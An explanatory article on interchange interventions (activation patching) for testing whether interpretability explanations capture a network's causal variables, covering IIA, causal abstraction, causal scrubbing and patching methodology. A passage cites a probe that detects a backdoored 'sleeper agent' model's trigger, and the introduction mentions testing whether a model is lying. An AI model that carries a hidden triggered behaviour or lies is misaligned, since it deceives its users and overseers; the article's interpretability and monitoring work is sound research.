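# Interchange Interventions as Evidence That an Explanation Captures a Model's Causal Variables

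## Swapping internal states between two runs of a model

An interchange intervention, or swap, is an experiment on a neural network. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves part of its internal state, and writes that part into a second run on a different input. The experimenter then checks whether the second run's output matches what an explanation of how the network works implies it should be. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their answers, use this test to support claims of the form "this internal state is the variable X, and the model uses it". X can be something simple, such as the sum of two digits. It can also be whether the model believes a statement or is lying, and then it matters a good deal how strong the evidence from the test is.

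### What there is to copy

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces on a particular input are its activations. A researcher can read any activation exactly and overwrite it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this advantage with the situation of people who study brains, economies or the weather.

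Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it. If one leaves out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do for simplicity, the update at each layer is

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

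so the stream at any depth is the original encoding of the token plus everything that the layers so far have written. At the end the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens available to it, takes a weighted mix of what their streams contain, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time and transform what its stream already contains. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same stream, and an MLP layer combines them into a representation of the bridge. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, has 12 layers with 12 heads in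 each.

The site is the place in the model where the experimenter makes the copy, such as the residual stream after layer 6 at the last token or the output of a single head.

### Why reading a concept from a state is not enough

An easier way to study internal states is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about that property, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later computation uses.

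Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) give a very simple example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Their network takes three digits, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three hidden units, which hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the value of the second unit. A probe reads *i* + *j* perfectly from the first unit on every input, yet setting that unit to any other value would not change the output.

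Trained models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a language model picked the wrong candidate answer. On one of its tasks, a linear probe on the final-layer residual stream recovered the right answer in 73.9% of these failed trials, 37 times the chance rate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that separates true from false in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and splits it into features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many directions, only a few of them active at once. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

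A state can also affect a model's answer even when probes decode the answer from it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model, which treats each patch of the image as a token, to count black shapes on a grid. They ran it on an image with two objects, A and B, and on a copy without B, then copied the state at A's patch from the two-object run into the one-object run. A is in the same place in both images. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes on object patches at that depth recovered the count only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the states at those patches did not change the answer.

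Probes are still useful when we only need to know whether a model's internal state contains certain information. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The probe separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. A probe like this can work as a monitor even if nobody knows whether the model itself uses the direction the probe reads, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

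### One swap with numbers

The standard example comes from Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper. A network takes three digits (*a*, *b*, *c*) and always outputs their correct sum. The proposed explanation is that it first computes S = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. Such an explanation, written as a small causal model with named variables, is called a high-level model. We cannot confirm the explanation from the network's answers alone, because a network that added *b* and *c* first, or all three at once, would give the same answers.

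Take (1, 2, 3) as the base, the input whose run will receive the copied state, and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the input whose run supplies it. Left alone, the base run gives 6 and the source run gives 15. The experimenter now does the following:

1. Run the network on the source and save the state at the site where S is supposed to be.
2. Run it on the base, overwrite the state at that site with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
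3. Perform the same operation on the high-level model. S takes its source value, 4 + 5 = 9, while *c* keeps its base value, 3, and the prediction is 12.

The 12 is the counterfactual label, the output that the high-level model predicts after the swap. Neither run produces 12 alone, so just breaking the base run or replaying the source run is unlikely to produce it. Other hypotheses about the site predict other numbers. The table lists them for the original source and for a different one, (4, 7, 9), with the base still at (1, 2, 3).

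| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| *a* only | 9 | 9 |
| *b* only | 9 | 11 |
| *c* only | 9 | 12 |
| S = *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
| The final answer | 15 | 20 |

With the original source, a result of 6 means the site is irrelevant to this computation, 9 means it holds only one of the digits, and 15 means the experimenter copied too late, after the network had finished the sum. The swap can't rule out every alternative, because each digit in (4, 5, 6) is exactly 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so a site holding *b* + *c* would also give 12. The source (4, 7, 9) raises the digits by 3, 5 and 6, so each possibility gives a different result.

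A single swap can come out right by luck. Experimenters therefore run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the counterfactual label:

IIA = (swaps where output = counterfactual label) ÷ (all swaps)

With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network and the high-level model agree on every pair, for this variable and every other one in the high-level model, then the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

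Swapping an irrelevant site still gives the counterfactual label whenever base and source have the same *a* + *b*, so such a site scores 6.7% on the million pairs. A site that holds only *a*, or only the final answer, scores 10%. These scores are low because the task has 28 possible answers. In a task with two answers, an irrelevant site can score 50%. Geiger and colleagues deal with this in their experiments by computing success rates only over swaps that change the output label.

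### The same test on a sentence

Much of the evidence in this field comes from one small language task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used to study GPT-2 small. Here is a pair of prompts:

- Base: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (correct continuation: Mary)
- Source: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (correct continuation: John)

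Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds all the names in the sentence, removes the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attribute most of this computation to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, some use that signal to steer later heads away from that name, and the later heads copy the remaining name to the output.

They measure performance by the logit difference, the score for the correct name minus the score for the other. Over 100,000 prompts, it averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. If a site carries the information about which name is repeated, copying its state from the source run into the base run should make the model treat Mary as the repeated name. John's score should then exceed Mary's, making "Mary minus John" negative. Unlike IIA, the logit difference also captures swaps that shift the scores without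 changing which name scores higher.

The task remains in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and counts 79.7% of the model's answers as correct. The much higher figure of 99.3% comes from comparing only the two names' probabilities, and the correct name can be the more probable of the two without being the model's most likely next word. The correct name's average probability in Wang and colleagues' data was 49%.

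### Where the method came from

Swapping internal states resembles causal mediation analysis, an older method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them may affect the disease too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To find how much of this change passed through one neuron, they kept the nurse prompt and set the neuron to the value it had under the man prompt. This is a swap with the nurse sentence as base and the man sentence as source. In GPT-2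 small, swapping 10 attention heads had as much effect on one of their bias measures as swapping all 144.

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) set a more specific requirement, that the output follow a named variable, and introduced the term "interchange intervention". They studied BERT, a language model they trained further to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. Their high-level model has one variable, the relation between the two differing words, and reverses that relation if the sentences contain "not".

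They considered 36 sites, chose the most promising after a random trial, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. Agreement with the predictions was far from complete, but they found groups of examples within which every swap came out as predicted. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would have been less than one hundred-millionth. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but even the largest group contains less than 4% of the dataset's 2,678 examples. Larger groups may exist, because the search was greedy and covered only one site thoroughly. They concluded that BERT "at least partially" embeds the algorithm and acknowledged that the method still lacked a formal grounding.

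The 2021 paper tied the swap to the theory of causal abstraction. It also compared probes and swaps on a harder inference task. Probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every site that Geiger and colleagues examined in BERT, but swaps worked at only a few of them.

Many researchers now call the operation activation patching, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, treat the two names as equivalent. The copying is the same, but as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes, patching studies do not necessarily assume a complete high-level model. They often test only whether the copy moves the output towards the source's answer, which is a weaker test. In the counting model, Huang and Chang copied the state at one object's patch from a run with three objects into a run with one, and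 the answer rose to 2 and never to 3. The state at that patch clearly influences the answer, but the swap would have failed as a test of the claim that it holds the total count, because the counterfactual label would have been 3.

Even full agreement can mislead about what a state contains. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues used a learned search to find the part of the state to copy, and reached an IIA of 100% on an entailment task like the one from 2020. The copied state seemed to represent the relation between two words, but closer analysis showed that it held the identities of the two words separately, not their relation. The adding network could mislead in the same way. A site that stores *a* and *b* separately, for later layers to add, gives 12 with the first source and 14 with the second, exactly as a site that stores their sum would.

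## What a perfect swap score proves and what it leaves untested

The swap test passes a site that stores *a* and *b* separately. Whether this is a flaw in the test depends on the exact claim that a perfect score is meant to support. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined that claim precisely for causal models in general and called it constructive abstraction. Geiger and colleagues apply it to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*.

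### Constructive abstraction

The definition uses a partition and a set of value maps to compare a detailed causal model, here the network with one variable per unit, to a high-level model. The partition sorts the network's units into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of units that correspond to nothing in the explanation. Each value map turns the state of one group into a value of that group's high-level variable.

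*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) illustrates this with an example that Beckers and Halpern used. After a campaign with two advertisements, 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed model has a variable for each vote and one for the total. The high-level model splits the voters into three groups of 33. It has a variable for the number of yes votes in each group and one for whether the petition passes, which requires more than 49 yes votes. The value map for each group adds up its votes.

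Suppose someone forces the first group to vote in a pattern with 20 yes votes, while the other two groups cast 15 and 16. The detailed model gives a total of 51, which translates to "passes". We can also translate the forced pattern first, to "group 1 = 20". The high-level model then computes 20 + 15 + 16 = 51, so the petition passes. The two routes agree for every possible pattern because only the number of yes votes matters. If the first voter's vote counted double, two patterns with 20 yes votes could lead to different results, and the high-level model would no longer be an abstraction of the detailed one.

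The general condition is

translate(network after intervention *i*) = high-level model after translate(*i*)

It must hold for every intervention that has a translation, and it compares the values of all the high-level variables, including the intermediate ones.

Value maps discard information by design. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson target, but saying that crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet. By the same reasoning, a site that stores *a* and *b* separately counts as S = *a* + *b*, since its value map can add the two numbers just as the map for a group of voters adds votes. The definition concerns how a state affects the rest of the computation, so a perfect score does not establish the stronger claim that the state contains only the sum.

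### What 100% over all pairs establishes

Nobody knows a trained network's value maps in advance, so the swap derives them from the inputs. The state that the site takes on the input (4, 5, 6) gets the value 9, because S is 9 on that input in the high-level model. This gives a value to every state that some input produces and to no other. A state halfway between two real ones has no value, so the explanation makes no prediction about it. Lorenz and Tull therefore use a separate name, interchange abstraction, for the weaker relation that covers only states the network produces. In the voting example, by contrast, the condition holds for every pattern of votes anyone could impose.

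Suppose the adding network gives the counterfactual label on all million pairs. Some of these pairs use the same input as base and source. Swapping changes nothing in those pairs, so the network must add correctly on all 1,000 inputs. Two sources with the same sum must also give the same output on every base. Their states may differ, but not in a way that affects the answer. Two sources with different sums give different outputs, so their states at the site cannot be identical. The value map therefore never has to assign two values to one state.

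When the high-level model has a single intermediate variable, as here, a perfect score over all pairs implies causal abstraction. Erik Jenner and colleagues cite a proof by Geiger's group in an Alignment Forum post that compares several tests of this kind. The guarantee holds for the inputs in the set and the states they produce, and it takes the choice of site as given. Papers differ in what they call abstraction. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states the condition directly as agreement under swaps for every base and source.

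The number of possible swaps grows quickly with the number of variables. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. Three possible shapes in four places make 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for swapping one variable, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources for swapping both. Their code confirmed that the condition holds for all of these. For the 2021 adding network, Geiger and colleagues instead proved abstraction mathematically. Neither approach carries over easily to a language model. The 100,000 IOI prompts that Wang and colleagues used would make ten billion ordered pairs.

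### What the score leaves out

In practice researchers estimate the IIA from a sample, which makes it an average over some distribution P of pairs:

IIA = E[ 1 if N(*b*, site ← *s*) = H(*b*, X ← *s*), otherwise 0 ]

where *b* is the base, *s* the source, N the network's output after the swap, H the counterfactual label, and E the average over P. The experimenter chooses P. Inputs outside it have no effect on the score, so a site that passes every swap with single digits may still fail on two-digit numbers.

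The formula also compares only outputs, whereas the definition of abstraction compares every variable. An explanation can therefore score perfectly while including a variable that the network doesn't compute, a problem Jenner and colleagues call "hallucinated circuits". For example, suppose we add a variable *a* × *c* that nothing else depends on to the high-level adding model, and assign it to a unit with no effect on the network's output. Swapping that unit never changes the network's answer, and the high-level model predicts no change, so the false claim that the unit represents *a* × *c* scores 100%.

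Swapping one variable at a time allows another kind of error. Jenner and colleagues describe a network that runs five copies of the same computation and outputs their majority vote. Changing one copy can't change the majority, so an explanation can assign different, false roles to the copies and still pass every one-variable swap. Early versions of the interchange test swapped only one variable at a time. Later versions swap several together, which exposes this error but not the hallucinated variable.

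Catching the hallucinated variable requires comparing intermediate values. Jenner has proposed a test that learns the value maps explicitly and checks each step of the computation against the next. It would reject the claim about *a* × *c* unless the unit carried that product. But it is more lenient when a network averages two copies of a circuit, and will often accept an explanation that mentions only one. The step-by-step test also treats small errors differently from IIA, which can be low even when an explanation is nearly correct at every step. For example, if a network simulates a double pendulum in 64-bit arithmetic and the explanation describes the same simulation in 32-bit arithmetic, each step is almost right, but over a long simulation the errors grow until the outputs disagree completely.

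A perfect swap score also leaves untested the parts of the network that the explanation assigns to no variable. During a swap, these parts keep their base values or are computed from the states around them, and the experimenter never changes them on their own. Suppose two units, *u* and *v*, both hold *c*, and the network computes its output as S + 2*u* − *v*. Every swap of S gives the right output, because 2*c* − *c* = *c*. An explanation in which *v* is irrelevant would therefore get a perfect score on S, although changing *v* alone changes the output.

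The last gap affects how to read ordinary, imperfect scores. As with the irrelevant site in the adding network, a swap that does nothing still succeeds on every pair that keeps its label, meaning that the counterfactual label equals the base run's own correct answer. The share of such pairs, *q*, is therefore a floor under the score, and it is 50% if half the pairs in a two-answer task keep their label. The score splits into two parts:

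IIA = *q* × (accuracy on pairs that keep it) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy on pairs that change it)

If *q* = 0.5 and there are no errors on the pairs that keep their label, an IIA of 75% means that only half the swaps that should have changed the answer did so. In the task with shapes, a random pair of shapes matches one time in three, so swapping the first variable should leave the label unchanged in 5/9 of cases, and a swap that does nothing scores 56%. Copying the final answer from the source also scores 56%, though it is no evidence about the intermediate variable. If only the pairs whose label should change are counted, as in the 2021 experiments, a swap that does nothing scores zero.

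### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing, which directly tests the parts of a model that an explanation leaves out. The experimenter makes only replacements that should leave the output unchanged if the explanation is right. In the adding network with base (1, 2, 3), the state at the site for S may come from (0, 3, 8), which has the same *a* + *b*, while any unit that is irrelevant under the explanation takes its value from a random input. The output should still be 6. With the faulty explanation above, taking *v* from an input whose third digit is 8 changes the output to 3 + 6 − 8 = 1.

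However, causal scrubbing, as Jenner and colleagues describe it, compares averages over many inputs, so errors can cancel. In this example, the resampled *v* is too high as often as it is too low, so the average output stays the same. Researchers usually apply the method to the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. The average loss would rise here because errors in both directions add to it.

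When one unit feeds several later ones, scrubbing treats each path from input to output as if it had its own copy of every unit along the way. This lets the experimenter mix more inputs than ordinary swaps allow, which can expose failures that those swaps miss, but the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

The method always passes an explanation in which every unit and all the information in it matter, because such an explanation permits no replacements. The interchange test can reject such an explanation because it makes changes that should alter the answer. Jenner and colleagues think that each test accepts some explanations the other rejects, though they have not written out a counterexample for every pair of methods they compare.

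### Splitting the inputs by where the explanation holds

An IIA of 78% might mean that the explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right on most inputs and badly wrong on the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a graph to tell these cases apart. Each node is an input that the model answers correctly. They run swaps between all pairs of inputs and connect two nodes if the swap gives the counterfactual label in both directions. A fully connected set of nodes is a region, or "bucket", where the explanation holds perfectly. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so they search greedily from the ten best-connected nodes and accept sets with at least 98% of the possible edges. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

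Their clearest result comes from a version of GPT-2 small that they trained to evaluate the formula (*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃, where each *o* says whether two tokens match or differ. They tested a deliberately crude explanation that assigned the whole formula's value to a site in layer 7, and got an IIA of about 78%. In one bucket, "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was almost always false, so the formula's value was just *o*₃. In the other bucket, "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was true. This suggests that the site carries only *o*₃. The score fits that reading, because a site that holds only *o*₃ would score 81% when tested as the whole formula if the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time.

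They then made "*o*₁ and *o*₂" a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated *o*₁ from *o*₂. The result favoured the original formula, (*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃, over (*o*₁ or *o*₃) and (*o*₂ or *o*₃), which gives the same answer on every input.

The second task used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt lists ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks about one of them. According to the explanation, the model finds the position of the relevant statement and looks up the answer there. Only 24% of the possible edges were present. The bucket where the explanation worked consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, a pattern that earlier researchers had found by inspecting positions one at a time. A classifier given only the position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features of the model's internal state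 reached 98%.

In the third task, Li and colleagues tested whether a part of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state represents the language people speak in a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones. These two high scores are weak evidence because a swap that did nothing would score 100%. When both cities are English-speaking, for example, the label after the swap is "English", which is also the base run's answer. The same problem affects the second bucket in the logic task, where the formula is always true. Li and colleagues conclude that the state they found separates a few large language groups but fails on swaps between languages, and they do not treat the 98% as a success. Anyone who uses the method should check how many labels change within a bucket before saying that the explanation holds there.

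### How many swaps are enough

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with the uncertainty that comes from trying only some of the pairs. The experimenter first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and the score is then an average over both, which a sample can estimate. If the experimenter fixes the number of swaps *n* in advance and draws them independently, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size for a margin of ±ε with confidence 1 − δ:

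*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the success rate to within 0.02 at 95% confidence takes ln(40) / 0.0008, or about 4,600 swaps. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible pairs, so 4,600 is enough for a million pairs or ten billion. When every swap in the sample succeeds, an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound. After 4,600 successes, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.065%. That still allows about 650 failures among the adding network's million pairs, and they could all involve the same kind of input.

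The formula is not valid if the experimenter keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. To allow this, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. The simplest version spreads the 5% chance of error over all possible stopping points and needs about 31,000 swaps for a margin of 0.02. A second version adapts to how much the scores vary. In Asiaee's experiments, it needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps than the simplest version to certify a high score.

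One experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits. The high-level models were smaller networks that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, every kept unit had a fixed probability of taking its value from a second image, and the score was how often the small and large networks agreed. The table gives the scores for networks that kept 256 units.

| How the smaller network was made | Swap probability 0.5 | Swap probability 0.1 |
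|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activity varies most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merge units, using fitted weighted sums | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Keep units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 |

With a swap probability of 0.1, 64 tests were enough to certify a score of at least 0.90 for the first of these networks, but with 0.5, none of the reduced networks could be certified at that level. The explanation is the same in both cases, so "99% fidelity" means little unless the paper also states how the interventions were drawn. The do-nothing floor probably accounts for part of the gap, since replacing a tenth of the units should often leave the predicted digit unchanged.

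The choice of interval can also matter. In a comparison at swap probability 0.5, the merged and random networks differed by 0.033. The simple sequence's margin of 0.067 was too wide to distinguish them, but the adaptive sequence's margin of 0.016 was narrow enough.

Asiaee also tested groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by copying the heads' states from a normal prompt into a corrupted one and measuring how much of the original logit difference came back. This measures the effect of components and doesn't test a high-level variable. A group of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, and 102 tests were enough to certify at least 90%. A group of only 3 heads recovered 96.4% and needed 110 tests. Both certificates are valid, but they don't settle which group better explains how the model does the task. The unit that supposedly holds *a* × *c* would also earn a certificate. Asiaee acknowledges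 that the method estimates a score reliably but can't determine whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

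## Choosing the input pairs, the output measure and the component to swap

A swap score depends on which inputs the experimenter pairs, which component they copy and how they measure the change in the output. A large sample can make the score more precise, but it doesn't remove this dependence. The same is true when the experimenter copies a whole state instead of using a learned search to find the part that matters.

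### What differs between the two inputs

A swap carries over everything that differs between base and source at the copied site. The two IOI prompts from earlier, shortened here to "Mary and John … John" (the base) and "Mary and John … Mary" (the source), differ in two ways. They repeat different names, and the repeated name comes second in the base's list of names but first in the source's. Suppose the site carries a signal that tells later heads which name to avoid. The signal could mean "avoid Mary" or "avoid the first name", and either would switch the answer from Mary to John. Two other sources separate these possibilities:

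| Source | What changes | Answer if the site holds the repeated name | Answer if the site holds its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Name and position | John | John |
| John and Mary … Mary | Name only | John | Mary |
| John and Mary … John | Position only | Mary | John |

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give similar advice for studying facts. If the base is "The Colosseum is in", a source in Italian traces where the model represents the prompt's language, while "The Louvre is in" traces where it represents the landmark. A swap can't reveal how the model handles anything the two prompts share. For example, swapping between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can't reveal a component that makes the model answer with a country, because both prompts call for one.

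Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of which names to alter can hide the most important heads in a known circuit. GPT-2 small has three main "name mover" heads, which copy the name that isn't repeated to the output in the IOI task. Their swaps missed most of these heads when they altered only the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they altered the other two names instead.

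Multiple-choice questions raise the same problem, because the letter of the correct option and its content can change together. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of altered prompt, one that changes the correct letter and one that changes the correct content.

### Random noise or a matched prompt

Researchers often call the prompt whose answer they want to explain "clean" and the altered version "corrupted". In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied where GPT-2 XL stores facts by adding random noise to the initial vectors of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored clean states one location at a time to see where the right answer came back. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with using a matched prompt, which replaces the original subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum".

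Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched prompts on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise gave a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but the peak barely stood out with matched prompts. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, and they found some evidence for this in the IOI task. On clean prompts, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the correct name. A matched prompt preserves this pattern with the two names exchanged, but noise leaves 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that direct the name movers' attention. This recovered the full logit difference with matched prompts (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 with noise. Anyone who used noise alone would conclude that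 these heads account for about half of the behaviour.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since matched prompts gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J. The amount of noise also matters, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model can still find the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng's group used.

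Matched prompts have since become the usual choice. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that few people still used noise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes MIB, a benchmark that assigns fixed altered inputs to each example so that competing methods use the same pairs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, also teaches swaps between minimally different prompts. A matched prompt keeps the model in distribution, but it can still change two features at once, as the first source in the table does.

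### Copying in one direction or the other

To test whether a component's clean state is necessary for the answer, the experimenter can copy its corrupted state into the clean run and see whether the answer is lost. To test whether the clean state is sufficient, they can copy it into the corrupted run and see whether the answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can disagree, using two small circuits in which components A and B feed a component C, which produces the answer. A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

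| Circuit | Corrupted state into clean run | Clean state into corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A and B | Copying A or B breaks the answer | Copying A or B alone does nothing |
| C = A or B | Copying A or B alone does nothing | Copying A or B restores the answer |

In the OR circuit, A plays a part even though it isn't necessary. In the AND circuit, A can look irrelevant when tested in the other direction, because it isn't sufficient alone. Averaging over both directions doesn't help. If the claim is that A carries the answer, its IIA is 50% in both circuits, because A succeeds in one direction and fails in the other.

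The tests can also give a positive result that holds only for the chosen prompts. If a clean prompt turns on A but not B in the OR circuit, removing A breaks the answer. A therefore looks necessary, although B could have produced the same answer on another prompt. In the AND circuit, a corrupted prompt that turns off only A makes A look sufficient, because B is still on.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If experimenters replace both words with random ones, restoring the neuron restores the answer, but restoring the head doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean state already reflects what the head copied. A component late in the network can therefore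 restore the answer without doing much of the computation itself. To find out how the parts connect, experimenters use path patching, which lets a copied state affect only one chosen later component.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a third kind of circuit, in which the contributions of A and B add up. Copying in either direction finds both parts of such a circuit. But most automated circuit-finding methods copy only corrupted states into clean runs, so they can't recover complete OR circuits. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore combines the two directions.

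How often this matters depends on how common OR circuits are. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares them to a philosophy example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated exact redundancy of this kind in a large language model, and that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component can still be detected. He still recommends testing in both directions, because some kinds of feature may have more redundant copies than others.

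### How to measure the change

Suppose a model has only three possible next words, "Mary", "John" and "the", and the experimenter copies clean states into a corrupted run to try to restore the answer "Mary". Copying either head A or head B adds 2 to the score for "Mary". A third swap damages the model, so it stops favouring "John" and produces "the" instead.

| Run | Scores for Mary, John, "the" | Logit difference (Mary − John) | Probability of Mary | Top word |
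|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 1, 4, 2 | −3 | 4% | John |
| Copy head A | 3, 4, 2 | −1 | 24% | John |
| Copy heads A and B | 5, 4, 2 | +1 | 71% | Mary |
| Damaging swap | 1, 1, 4 | 0 | 5% | "the" |

The two heads contribute equally, and copying each one raises the logit difference by 2. Probability rises by 20 percentage points for the first head and 46 for the second. Accuracy rises only when the second head is copied, so head B appears responsible for the whole improvement. If the experimenter copied B first, head A would appear responsible instead. However, the damaging swap raises the logit difference more than copying head A does, even though it doesn't raise Mary's score. The experimenter can catch this error by looking at the two names' scores separately.

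Probability is also poor at detecting components that work against the right answer. In the example, a head that takes 2 off Mary's score lowers her probability by less than 4 percentage points, because it was only 4% to begin with. Zhang and Nanda ran into this problem with a head in GPT-2 small that is known to hurt performance on the IOI task. The correct name had a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no swap could lower it by more than that. The head lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet their detection threshold, but they detected the head using the logit difference. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) still measures the effect of attention heads by the change in probability, despite the advice to avoid it.

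The choice of output measure can change where a computation seems to happen. Using matched factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

The output measure also affects comparisons between copying one component and copying several. Meng's group restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. They measured probability, which may explain part of the gap. In the example above, heads A and B each add 20 points alone but 66 together, about 1.6 times the sum, even though their scores simply add. Real cooperation between layers may explain the rest, because the joint effect was usually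 at least 20% larger than the sum across the measures they tried. Whatever the cause, a peak from restoring five layers is evidence about the group and doesn't show that the computation happens in the middle layer.

Researchers often rescale the result so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Asiaee's version of the recovery ratio sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This keeps the statistics simple but gives a harmful component the same score as an irrelevant one. The ratio also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.5 and whose clean score is positive. This filter gives recovery a usable range but limits the findings to prompts the model handles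 well.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when searching for components, though they recommend computing several measures. They consider accuracy reasonable for confirming a finished explanation, and IIA uses it for this purpose.

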